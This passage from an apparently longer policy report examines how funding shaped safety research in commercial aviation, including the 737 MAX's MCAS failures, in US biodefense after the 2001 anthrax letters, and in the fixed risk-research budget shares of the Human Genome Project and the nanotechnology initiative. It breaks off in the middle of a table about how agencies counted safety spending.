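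In its final report of February 1997, the commission recommended cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent within ten years. It also called for more research on human error, which had contributed to over 60 percent of accidents, and on aging wires and pumps, which neither manufacturers nor airlines considered a serious danger. NASA promised about $500 million over five years. Flight International reports that NASA moved this money from "low-priority" aviation research, and that its administrator, Daniel Goldin, declined to ask for more. The safety share of NASA's aviation research therefore rose without an increase in the total budget.

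The FAA, manufacturers, airlines and unions formed what became the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). In AeroSafety World (2007), the FAA analyst Robert Matthews describes how it worked. One group of experts reconstructed the chain of events in well-documented cases of a type of accident, such as flying a working plane into the ground. For each error or failure, the group listed changes that might have broken the chain. A second group assessed whether each change was technically possible, affordable and quick enough. The experts began with 106 possible changes for crashes into terrain, 192 for accidents during landing and 292 for loss of control, and reduced these to a small number of projects.

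CAST then scored each project against past accidents. Put simply, if a warning device had a 60 percent chance of preventing a crash that killed 100 people, CAST credited it with preventing 60 deaths. CAST divided each project's score by its cost to decide which projects to do first. It had chosen 65 projects by October 2007 and finished 40 of them. It estimated their cost at $540 million over 13 years, and expected them to cut the average cost of accidents from $90 to $32 per flight, saving more than $670 million a year.

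The work cost about $40 million a year in an industry that earned over $300 billion. By these estimates, companies could afford it without a surge of capital, but they had to agree on what to do. CAST's members had reason to cooperate because one airline's crash could frighten every airline's passengers. Nuclear utilities had a similar reason after 1979.

### How much did the money explain?

Three different figures describe the result. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reported at the deadline that the rate of fatal accidents had fallen by about 65 percent, to one in about 4.5 million departures. CAST estimated that its projects had removed 73 percent of the risk, based on scores its own experts had given them. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that fatality risk fell 83 percent from 1998 to 2008. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* credits CAST's projects for that fall,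 whereas NHTSA (2016), the federal road safety agency, also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities.

The result also depends on the goal's baseline years, 1994 to 1996. *Aviation Safety* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, counts an average of 6 fatal commercial accidents a year in that period, fewer than the 8.5 a year from 1988 to 1997. But the accidents were unusually deadly. Defense Daily puts the death toll for fiscal years 1994 to 1996 at 800, or about 267 a year, compared with an average of 176 a year from 1988 to 1997. Deaths could have fallen by a third from the baseline just by returning to that average.

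The worldwide trend gives another comparison. MIT News lists Barnett's estimates by decade.

| Period | Boardings per passenger death | Improvement over previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 to 1977 | 350,000 | |
| 1978 to 1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988 to 1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998 to 2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008 to 2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018 to 2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

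Flying became about twice as safe in the decade after the goal was set, much as it had in the decades before. If American safety would have improved at the same rate anyway, the long trend accounts for about three-quarters of the 65 percent fall in accidents. For every 100 accidents at the start, the trend would have left 50, and new efforts would have cut those to 35, a further reduction of 30 percent.

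But the White House commission described the American accident rate as "low, but flat" over the previous two decades. If the rate would otherwise have stayed flat, the new efforts, including new aircraft and rules, could explain the whole fall. The two series measure different things, so neither calculation can establish how much of the fall the new efforts caused. Still, the flat American rate makes it more likely that something changed after 1997.

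Research that began in 1997 probably contributed little to the early gains. GAO found in 2000 that CAST and its sister teams had made the most progress on problems that others had already studied. It also warned that fatal accidents were too rare to show whether any single measure worked. Of the five teams that had begun making changes, only one had another way to assess their effect.

Ground warning systems that use digital maps are a stronger example than most of funding leading to safer technology. The money was spent on military capability, and the safety benefit came years later without anyone having planned it. Older systems sensed only the ground directly below, so they gave pilots little time before a steep mountain. The newer ones compare the plane's position with a digital map of the terrain ahead. The military had already developed such maps, and the Defense Department released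 a version for civilian use in January 1997. According to AeroSafety World (2009), no plane with a working system of this kind had flown into the ground while under the crew's control by early 2009. Some crews have since crashed after ignoring the alarms, but the systems removed much of what had been one of the largest causes of death in aviation.

Recent death rates remain low, although the number of deaths varies widely from year to year. Cirium, an aviation data company, puts the passenger death rate at one per 27 million passengers in the five years to the end of 2024. The airlines' trade association IATA (2026) counted 394 deaths aboard commercial aircraft in 2025, about twice the five-year average. A single Air India crash killed 241 of those people, according to TTR Weekly's *IATA releases 2025 Safety Report* (2026). Barnett suggests that technology, training and the work of regulators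 and investigators all contributed to the long decline, but his paper with Reig Torra does not estimate their separate effects, and nobody has shown that safety improved faster when the industry had more money.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing had plenty of money in the 2010s, but it was short of time. It spent about $43 billion buying back shares between 2013 and early 2019. In December 2010, its European rival Airbus announced a version of the A320 with more efficient engines, and the following summer American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered hundreds of A320-family jets. Boeing gave up on designing a new plane and put larger engines on the 737, which had first flown in 1967.

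The new engines sat farther forward and higher than the old ones, and in some steep maneuvers they tended to push the nose up further. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. At first, the software acted only if two kinds of measurement indicated a problem, and it could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. During flight testing, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, dropped one of the measurements, and let it move the tail repeatedly, by up to 2.5 degrees each time. MCAS relied on a single sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the plane had two.

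Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognize a failure within seconds and respond correctly. But most pilots did not know MCAS existed. Boeing had promised airlines that crews trained on earlier 737s would not need simulator training, and it had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if they did. Boeing left the software out of pilots' manuals; mentioning it might have put that promise at risk.

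In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia triggered MCAS repeatedly until the plane crashed, killing 189 people. Within weeks, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. This risk research correctly indicated a serious danger, but the FAA told pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing revised the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed after the same kind of failure, killing 157.

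Boeing could easily have afforded to connect the second sensor or test the software on crews who had not heard of it. Externalities cannot explain most of its decision, because the crashes cost the company more than $20 billion, many times the cost of such precautions. Even a company that cared only about profit should have wanted them. Boeing's managers seem to have badly underestimated the chance of a crash while seeing the cost of delay clearly. In the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources may make firms safer when there are few competitors. Boeing had ample resources and one main rival, but it still hurried. However, the model assumes a catastrophe that would harm all competitors, which is not the case in a race to sell airliners.

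Regulators had also let Boeing check much of its own work. The FAA had long appointed manufacturers' employees to carry out parts of certification, because it lacked the staff and often the expertise to do everything itself. In 1997 the White House commission had wanted to go further and let mature manufacturers manage themselves "without unproductive FAA involvement." That advice was sensible if a long safety record showed that a company would remain careful, but it gave less protection when a careful company came under new pressure.

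The 737 MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020, after 20 months on the ground. The revised software compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and cannot overpower the pilots. Pilots now train in a simulator for a failure. That December, Congress gave the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who certify aircraft on its behalf.

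## American biodefense after the 2001 anthrax letters

In the fall of 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Congress responded by spending billions of dollars on biodefense, the work of protecting people from deliberate attacks with germs or toxins. Much of this money paid for security research, whereas in the nuclear and aviation cases most of the money went to organizations that built something, and their managers or the government decided how much went to research on the dangers. It is less clear how much useful work biodefense researchers could do with the money, and whether that work made people safer overall, since scientists who study anthrax usually need to keep samples that could be accidentally released or stolen.

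### A 28-fold increase in two years

Twenty-two people caught anthrax from the letters, and five died. The largest share of the new research money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the NIH. The table shows NIAID's budget in millions of dollars, taken from its *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005).

| Fiscal year | Biodefense | Other research | Biodefense share |
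|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 2% |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 | 8% |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 32% |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 | 39% |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 | 39% |

The 2003 figure excludes $371 million for laboratory buildings, which came from a separate account. The White House had requested the increase within months of the attacks. It was the largest ever for a single NIH institute, according to the abstract of *Expanded Biodefense Role for the National Institutes of Health* (Fauci, 2002), an article by NIAID's director. By comparison, doubling the whole NIH budget took five years.

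No field can train scientists that fast. In 2003 only $205 million of the $1,162 million went to research project grants, the usual way of paying university scientists. Much of the rest went to things an agency can buy more quickly. According to NIAID's accounts, its spending on research contracts rose from $344 million to $784 million in one year, and construction cost another $373 million. New laboratories take some years to increase a field's absorptive capacity, and the scientists who work in them then need funding.

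The average biodefense grant also nearly doubled in size, from $284,000 a year in 2001 to $546,000 in 2005, as spending on these grants rose about 18-fold and their number rose about 9-fold, from 95 to an estimated 887. The average cost of NIAID's other grants rose by only about a fifth. Part of the difference may come from larger projects with more animal experiments, and part from higher prices for the same work, but the budget figures don't show how much each contributed.

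Totals for the whole government are larger but harder to interpret. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson 2013) counted $78.8 billion for civilian biodefense from fiscal 2001 through the proposed budget for 2014. Only $13.9 billion of this, or 18 percent, went to programs solely for biodefense. The rest includes basic research on how infections work and grants that help hospitals prepare for any disaster. The $78.8 billion total therefore overstates spending on security research several times over.

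The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted over $36 billion of biodefense spending between 2001 and 2007. FAS's *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007* reports that only 2 percent of it was for preventing other countries and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons.

### A guaranteed buyer

Private investors had little reason to fund products such as anthrax vaccines, however much capital they had. Unlike a headache pill, which can be sold to millions of people, an anthrax vaccine has one likely customer, the government, which may lose interest before the vaccine is ready.

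Project BioShield, which became law in July 2004, addressed this by promising companies a buyer. Congress provided $5.6 billion in advance. Sell and Watson report that the money became available in three parts: $885 million in fiscal 2004, $2.5 billion in 2005 and $2.2 billion in 2009. Companies could therefore plan years ahead without depending on each annual budget.

The first large contract failed. In November 2004 the government agreed to pay VaxGen, a small California company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen had never brought a vaccine to market. The NIH had budgeted $240 million to scale up production of this type of vaccine, but BioShield paid only for doses that reached the stockpile, so VaxGen had to find money for the remaining work. The vaccine proved unstable in storage, and regulators put a planned clinical trial on hold. In December 2006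 the government canceled the contract without having received any doses.

Congress's auditors later concluded that officials had signed the contract too early in the vaccine's development, and that VaxGen had taken unrealistic risks by accepting its terms. Payment on delivery protected taxpayers from buying a useless product, but it discouraged large drug companies, which had safer ways to make money, and left VaxGen, a small company, without cash when it ran into trouble. The case suggests that a large sum may achieve little if it is available only at the end of a project. In December 2006, Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which could pay companies during development. The government kept buying an older anthrax vaccine that required more shots.

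Smallpox preparations went better. CIDRAP's *Proposed 2003 HHS budget includes a 45% boost in bioterrorism-related spending* lists $512 million for smallpox vaccine in fiscal 2002 and another $645 million for stockpiling other vaccines and drugs. Within a few years the country had enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, but the standard vaccine contained a live virus that could make people with weak immune systems seriously ill.

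The government therefore also paid for a safer vaccine. Sell and Watson list $120 million from the NIH to scale up production of vaccines based on MVA, a weakened virus that cannot multiply in human cells. BioShield later bought millions of doses of one version from the Danish company Bavarian Nordic. American regulators approved that version in 2019 for both smallpox and mpox, a related but usually much milder disease. Health officials mainly used this vaccine against mpox when the disease spread around the world in 2022. American studies estimated that two doses prevented between 66 and 89 percent of cases.

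This is a success for security funding, because ordinary demand would probably not have paid for the vaccine. But it took nearly twenty years, and the government almost wasted the vaccine. Millions of doses had expired before 2022, and when the outbreak began, the American stockpile had only a few thousand ready to use. Tecovirimat, a smallpox drug from the same program, was less useful against mpox. In a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, patients' sores healed no faster with it than with a placebo.

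### More papers, but fewer per dollar

Security rules for laboratories changed at almost the same time as the budget. The original rules followed a 1995 incident in which Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists, used a false letterhead to order plague bacteria by mail from a supply company. No law prevented him from having the bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Congress responded in 1996 with a law requiring laboratories to register before sending or receiving the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents (Morse, 2015, *Pathogen Security*).

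Laboratories that merely kept select agents did not have to register, so when the FBI asked in 2001 who had anthrax, the government could give it only an incomplete list. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred certain people from possessing select agents, and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of June 2002 required laboratories to register and scientists to pass background checks. The detailed rules took effect in February 2003, about four months into the fiscal year in which NIAID's biodefense budget grew sixfold.

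Some scientists feared that the rules would drive researchers away. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, tested this by counting research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. They excluded papers the rules would not affect, such as reviews, and separated studies that needed live, dangerous germs from those that did not. For comparison, they counted papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. They also compared the number of papers on each germ with federal funding for research on it.

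The field grew after 2002, with more papers published each year, more new authors, and more institutions taking part. Research did not become concentrated in a few favored laboratories, although some had expected it to. But many of the newcomers soon left, which did not happen among *Klebsiella* researchers. Average funding per paper also rose sharply, as the table shows. Its last column is calculated from the other two.

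| Germ | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The cost of a *Klebsiella* paper rose by half, although *Klebsiella* research faced no new security rules. If the cost of select agent research would otherwise have risen at the same rate, something else raised the cost of an anthrax paper by a further factor of about 3.7 and that of an Ebola paper by about 1.5. Dias and colleagues attributed this additional increase to the laws but, according to CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010), acknowledged that they could not match particular grants to particular papers.

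There is good evidence that the rules made research more expensive. Morse cites a 2004–2005 survey in which about 40 percent of select agent researchers said they had to use research funds for security upgrades. Scientists interviewed by Dias and colleagues complained of paperwork and slow transfers of samples. But Morse, who worked at the CDC, which helped run the select agent program, argues that the rules cannot explain the whole increase. Experiments on monkeys in a sealed laboratory cost far more than experiments in a dish, and the new money may have paid for more of them. Universities had also begun to charge more of their scientists' salaries to grants.

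A rapid increase in funding could make research look inefficient. Suppose every $1 million a field spends leads to 17 papers, but only after three years. If its budget jumps from $10 million to $100 million a year, scientists will still publish 170 papers a year for the first three years. Papers per million dollars will fall from 17 to 1.7 and then recover, although nobody has become less productive. Papers are also a poor measure of work on a vaccine, which may cost hundreds of millions of dollars and lead to only a few publications.

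*Klebsiella* is an imperfect comparison because research on it was not subject to the new rules and did not receive the same surge of money. *Salmonella* might be a better one. It is not a select agent, but biodefense money helped NIAID increase its funding for *Salmonella* research by 270 percent between 2000 and 2004. If papers on *Salmonella* also became several times as expensive, the surge was probably the main cause. If they did not, the cause is more likely to be the rules or the nature of the work on select agents.

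### The microbiologists' letter

In March 2005, 758 microbiologists complained in an open letter to NIH director Elias Zerhouni that the growth of biodefense had forced deep cuts in grants for basic research, as Miller reported in *Scientists*. In the letter, which Richard Ebright of Rutgers University helped organize, they objected to research of "high biodefense, but low public health significance," according to The Daily Princetonian's *Biologists criticize NIH focus* (2005). Ordinary bacteria kill many more Americans than anthrax and plague, which kill very few. Soon 77 NIH staff scientists made similar criticisms, and Zerhouni agreed to meet the organizers.

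NIAID replied that the new money had come on top of its existing budget. Its figures support this, since its non-biodefense spending rose by 52 percent between 2000 and 2005, slightly more than the 50 percent increase in such spending across the NIH. California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds* reports that Fauci added that other departments would have spent the extra $1.5 billion a year for similar purposes if the NIH had not taken it. Nobody can check that claim, but it is plausible, since Congress had voted for the money because of the attacks.

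The letter's statistics also had weaknesses. They covered grants from only four review panels, whereas NIAID said that up to 30 panels had reviewed applications for research on how bacteria work. They also compared a five-year period with one of four years and four months, which alone would make a steady flow of grants appear to shrink by 13 percent.

A NIAID table shows that its grants outside biodefense fell about 6 percent, from 3,478 in 2003 to an estimated 3,280 in 2005. NIAID blamed rising costs and a flat budget, and the wider boom in NIH funding also ended in this period. Some of the fall might come from bookkeeping, because NIAID had started paying for studies of anthrax and plague from biodefense money instead of its general microbiology budget. So the evidence that biodefense took money from other research is weak.

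Biodefense may still have drawn some researchers away from other fields. NIAID called this shift a normal response to new opportunities and did not deny that it was happening. It pointed out that applicants had similar chances in 2004, when 25.9 percent of biodefense applications and 23.5 percent of others succeeded. But success rates would also be similar if scientists had moved toward the money until most of the advantage disappeared. NIAID also argued, reasonably, that a microbiologist who switched from a common bacterium to plague might still learn something useful about both, since many bacteria share the same basic machinery. That doesn't show that the switch was the best use of the microbiologist's time.

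Both sides had a stake in the outcome. The signatories had received grants from the review groups in question or served on them, and NIAID was defending its largest new program.

### More laboratories, more people with access

Scientists study anthrax in biosafety level 3 laboratories, which have controlled airflow and other protections against airborne germs. Level 4 laboratories add full-body suits or sealed cabinets for viruses such as Ebola. The number of level 3 laboratories registered to work with select agents grew from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. According to CIDRAP's *Bush administration catalogs biodefense gains, promises more*, the NIH was funding 11 new high-security laboratories within a few years of the attacks.

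*Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (Gottron and Shea, 2009) notes that the country had been short of laboratories for diagnosis and research, so there was good reason to build some of them. But nobody was responsible for deciding how many the country needed. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) examined which agency was tracking the expansion and its combined risks. The auditors found that some agencies knew about the laboratories with select agents, but none was responsible for biosafety in all high-containment laboratories, according to The Scientist's *Centralize biolab oversight*. Five years later, the auditors still found oversight fragmented. They concluded that the expansion had followed individual agencies' missions and whatever funding Congress had approved, with no common strategy, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO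 says*.

Adding laboratories also increases the number of people who could misuse the pathogens in them, which matters even if nearly all of those people are trustworthy. By the end of 2012, more than 13,000 people had permission to handle select agents. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of using a pathogen in an attack, the chance of at least one attack in ten years would be about 12 percent. Doubling the number of people would raise it to about 23 percent. The one-in-a-million figure is invented for illustration, and most select agents are hard to turn into weapons.

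The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, carried out the 2001 attacks alone. He died by suicide in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department suggested that he had feared for the future of his vaccine research, which the attacks then revived. If this account is right, one of the field's own researchers caused the boom in biodefense research, perhaps intentionally.

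The case against Ivins has serious gaps. Investigators used genetic markers to link the spores in the letters to a flask he controlled, but other people had access to its contents. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The FBI had earlier pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who received a settlement worth $5.8 million. But the original bacteria very probably came from a laboratory even if Ivins was innocent, because the letters contained the Ames strain, which laboratories used for research.

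The first rules after the attacks kept out felons, fugitives and some foreigners, but they would have done little to stop an insider like the one the FBI described, a respected Army scientist. In 2010 the government began to address this by ordering stricter security for the most dangerous agents. The later requirements Morse lists include continuing checks on staff and annual training in recognizing suspicious behavior. The money for more laboratories therefore arrived years before the main protections against insiders. Those protections have been hard to relax because, as *Trimming tiers* points out, there are no clear criteria for taking an agent off the strictest list.

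Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported no thefts, 88 losses, and 639 possible releases. Investigators confirmed one of the losses. These figures are somewhat reassuring, but they provide little evidence about insiders, because bacteria multiply and a thief could take a tiny sample without changing the recorded stock.

In 2014 federal laboratories had several accidents of their own. A CDC bioterrorism laboratory sent anthrax samples that it wrongly believed were dead to less secure laboratories, where dozens of workers might have breathed in spores. None fell ill. The CDC also disclosed that one of its flu laboratories had shipped a sample contaminated with a dangerous bird flu virus. On July 11 the agency stopped sending high-hazard materials from its secure laboratories. Staff had also found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storage room on the NIH campus. Those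 vials predate the biodefense boom, and staff might have found them sooner with more money for stock-taking. The anthrax accident is better evidence for the critics, because it happened during security research.

### The dispute over flu research

The strongest objections concerned research that NIAID had funded to prepare for natural pandemics. In 2011 two teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, reported that they had made a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. They wanted to learn whether the virus could become a pandemic threat, which might help health officials recognize dangerous strains early. Critics argued that an accident, or somebody who copied the work, could start a pandemic.

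A federal advisory board first asked the teams to leave out key details, then changed its mind in 2012 and supported publishing revised papers. Some microbiologists thought existing controls were sufficient. In *Bioterrorism*, an editorial on the lessons of the anthrax attacks, Imperiale and Casadevall (2011) called oversight of the life sciences "functional and robust." But in October 2014, after the accidents at the CDC, the government paused funding for research expected to make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous. It ended the pause in December 2017 and required extra review of such projects.

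In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory had a 1-in-10,000 to 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, argued that the chance was many orders of magnitude lower because his laboratory had extra protections.

Better risk research could have narrowed this gap. During the pause, the government hired consultants to estimate the danger, but they could only compare the risks of different experiments, because nobody had collected the data needed to calculate the absolute chance of an accident. The consultants thought fairly simple studies could supply much of this data. By then, NIAID had spent more than a billion dollars a year on biodefense for over a decade, and such studies would have cost a tiny fraction of that.

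## The genome project and nanotechnology: fixed shares for risk research

One way to support neglected risk research is to set aside a fixed percentage of a program's budget for it, so that its funding grows with the program. The United States did this for the Human Genome Project, the international effort from 1990 to 2003 to read the complete human genetic sequence. It had no such rule for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of about 1 to 100 billionths of a meter. The agencies in the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in 2001, chose how much to spend on risk research and reported the total each year. By 2010 that total was about 5 percent of the initiative's budget, similar to the genome project's share, but auditors and outside experts disputed how much of it was really risk research.

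### From 3 to 5 percent

James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, was the first head of the NIH's part of the genome project. At a press conference in October 1988, he answered a reporter's question by committing 3 to 5 percent of the budget to studying the project's effects on society, a decision he made on his own. Employers and insurers might turn away people whose genes showed a risk of disease, and American states had sterilized people for eugenic reasons. Yet the program began "almost as an afterthought," said Jean McEwen, who later directed it, according to NHGRI (2014), the NIH institute that runs it.

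The work became known as ELSI research, for ethical, legal and social implications. Much of it is risk research, since it examines possible harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022) report in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* that the share started at 3 percent of the NIH genome center's budget and reached 5 percent in 1991. The Department of Energy, which ran the other American part of the project, reserved nothing until Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a 1989 hearing. It then set aside 3 percent. In 1993 Congress made 5 percent the legal minimum for the NIH's share.

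The program's budget rose from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $22 million in 2020, and ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) reports $23.53 million for fiscal 2023. Nobody had to argue for each increase separately. But the program's share stayed close to the legal minimum, at 5.1 to 5.4 percent of the institute's outside research budget from 2018 to 2021, although the law allowed the institute to spend more.

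The NIH program continued after the project it was meant to study had ended. The 1993 mandate did not cover the Department of Energy, which eventually ended its own program. No similar law requires a developer to keep a voluntary promise, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute for alignment.

### What the genome money bought

By September 1991 the NIH had paid for 25 research grants and ten conferences on subjects such as genetic privacy and insurance. It later funded university centers and spent about 18 percent of the 2020 budget on training. According to Dolan and colleagues, almost no literature on the social effects of new technologies existed before the program. They work in the field and are affiliated with a center that the program funds, so they have a stake in the program's reputation. Even so, the steady money clearly increased the field's capacity to absorb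 funding.

The money also influenced what people studied. In 2000 a review group suggested that the NIH's standard research grant might explain why the program had produced so few legal, philosophical or economic analyses. Some bioethicists feared that genome money would draw scholars away from more pressing medical questions and make them reluctant to criticize the project that paid them.

The program's best-known claim to influence is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which restricts how health insurers and employers use genetic information. An ELSI task force took an early step in 1992 by sending recommendations on insurance to the White House group planning health care reform. That reform failed, but a 1996 law stopped group health plans from treating a genetic risk as a preexisting condition in people who were not ill. By then, members of Congress had begun introducing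 broader bills, but Congress took more than a decade to pass one.

ELSI research gave this debate evidence and draft rules before genome sequencing was cheap enough for ordinary medical care. It is less clear whether the law would have failed without this research, because patient groups and Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson at the NIH, campaigned for it. The law is also incomplete, since it does not cover life insurance.

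The task force belonged to a working group that advised both agencies. The agencies paid its costs from their administrative budgets, not from the money reserved for ELSI grants. In 1996 Collins vetoed the group's plan for a book on behavioral genetics, and its chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned in protest. Collins denied silencing the group but said its autonomy needed limits. An outside evaluation then found the group's mandate too broad for any single body. The remaining members resigned, and by 1997 the group's policy work had ended. The groups that replaced it mainly reviewed grants and suggested priorities.

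The 5 percent share continued throughout. Congress had protected the researchers' funding but had given them no power over decisions. Watson may have preferred it that way. Andrews reported hearing him say that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done." She is a hostile witness, and he may have been joking. But *Grand Challenges in Global Health* reports that he also said of the program, "It kept us from being attacked." If he was right, the set-aside may have helped capability research by protecting its budget from critics.

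In 1992, a congressional committee found that the two ELSI programs were designed mainly to support academic research, and recommended a commission to advise on policy. The philosopher Philip Kitcher later argued that the program paid too little attention to steering genetic research itself, and that its place inside the genome project prevented independent criticism. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* builds on his argument and proposes that 5 percent of geoengineering research budgets go to independent studies of this kind.

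The program's defenders reply that scholarship often influences policy indirectly. ELSI findings informed a government advisory report that became evidence in the case that ended US patents on natural human genes. They also contributed to better consent forms and to NIH rules for sharing genomic data. Dolan and colleagues think it would be a mistake to require every such program to show a direct effect on policy. They recommend that funders make somebody responsible for turning the research into proposals officials can use.

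A percentage of the genome budget is also not an estimate of how much work the problems need. When the sociologist Troy Duster took over the working group from Andrews, he called the split of 95 percent for sequencing and 5 percent for social consequences absurd and asked, "What about 50:50?"

### Spending on nanotechnology's risks

Federal agencies had spent more than $5 billion on nanotechnology research by the end of fiscal 2006. Nanoparticles can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance, and some can enter cells or pass from the lungs into the blood. The agencies reported research on these dangers as "environmental, health, and safety" spending. The table uses figures from GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012).

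| Fiscal year | Reported safety spending | In 2010 dollars | Share of nanotechnology research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $37.7 million | $43.3 million | 3% |
| 2007 | $48.3 million | $53.5 million | 3% |
| 2008 | $67.9 million | $71.9 million | 4% |
| 2009 | $74.5 million | $76.6 million | 4% |
| 2010 | $90.2 million | $90.2 million | 5% |

The figures leave out $12 million of temporary stimulus money in 2009. Total nanotechnology research grew more slowly over the same period, from about $1.3 billion to $1.9 billion. If safety research had kept its 2006 share, it would have reached about $55 million in 2010. Another $8 million was added when the government began counting two more agencies, one of which, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had been studying the risks for years without being counted. Growth in the main budget and the two added agencies leave about $27 million of the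 increase unexplained.

Public criticism is a more likely cause of the extra spending than an accident, because outside scientists and Congress had pressed agencies to do more, but the budget figures cannot prove it. No disaster forced the increase. In 2006 a German company recalled a sealant spray called Magic Nano after users had trouble breathing, and journalists treated it as a warning about nanotechnology, but the spray turned out to contain no nanoparticles.

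### Maynard's review

The most influential critic was Andrew Maynard, a physicist at the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a think-tank program in Washington. Physics Today's *Nanotech risk research needs strategy money* (2006) reports that when he presented his review that year, he opened a jar of powder containing nanoparticles, asked whether it was safe to breathe, and said nobody knew.

In *Nanotechnology*, Maynard (2006) used an inventory of federally funded projects that his organization had compiled the year before. Its staff graded each project by relevance to health and environmental risks. "Highly relevant" projects dealt specifically with the risks of engineered nanomaterials. The broader grade also included work on new applications that might reveal something about risk, and on particles produced unintentionally, such as welding fumes. The table compares the results with the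 government's estimate, in millions of dollars a year.

| Agency | Government estimate | All relevant research | Highly relevant research |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 24.0 | 19.0 | 2.5 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| NIH | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Others | 4.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Total | 38.5 | 30.6 | 10.8 |

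The highly relevant work came to about 1 percent of the nanotechnology budget. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic science of all kinds, accounted for more than three-quarters of the gap between this figure and the government's total.

Maynard acknowledged that the inventory had limits. Some agencies were slow to provide information, and his figures covered calendar 2005, while the government's covered the fiscal year that began that October. He thought the gap was too large for these problems to explain. He was also asking for more money, at least $100 million over two years, although he wanted it to go to agencies responsible for health and the environment.

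Officials had first claimed to spend about $100 million a year on research relevant to risk. After critics objected, the officials adopted a stricter definition and published the $38.5 million estimate without a list of projects. They said risk research was hard to separate from other nanotechnology work. In 2008 the government published a research strategy that listed projects and put the 2006 total at $68 million. *Federal nanotech risk research plan still comes up short* (2008) reports that David Rejeski, who directed Maynard's organization, called that figure inflated and said only 40 percent of the listed projects were highly relevant.

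By then, auditors had made their own count, which brought the number of totals for the same year to four. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) examined 119 projects that five agencies had reported as safety research and found that 22 had a different main purpose. Many of the 22 used nanotechnology to filter water, clean up polluted soil or detect toxic gases. The agencies explained that a change in the reporting system had abolished the category for environmental uses, so officials had put these projects in the closest one left.

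| Count of safety research in 2006 | Amount | Share of $1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Government strategy of 2008 | $68 million | 5.2% |
| Annual budget report | $37.7 million | 2.9% |
| GAO's audit of five agencies | $30.5 million | 2.3% |
| Maynard (2008), highly relevant work only | $13 million | 1.0% |

The highest total is five times the lowest. Maynard took his $13 million from the government's own list of projects, so the dispute was mainly about what counts as safety research. The official definition also left out some useful work. For example, the NIH was developing nanoparticles to deliver drugs, and its researchers had to learn how toxic the particles were and whether they built up in the body. The $37.7 million excluded this spending because safety was not its main purpose.

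### One project counted three ways

GAO found that agencies used three different rules for counting nanotechnology research that only partly concerned safety. For example, a $1 million project on a particle that carries a cancer drug to a tumor might include $600,000 for testing how well the drug arrives and $400,000 for testing whether the particles damage healthy organs. The NIH assigned each project to a single category. The National Science Foundation and NIST divided a project's cost between categories. The occupational safety institute and the FDA counted all their nanotechnology research as safety research because they considered safety part of their mission.

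Now suppose the agency has a $100 million nanotechnology budget, which includes ten of these projects and $2 million of research purely on safety.

| Rule | Safety research in one project | Agency's reported safety share |
|---|---|---|
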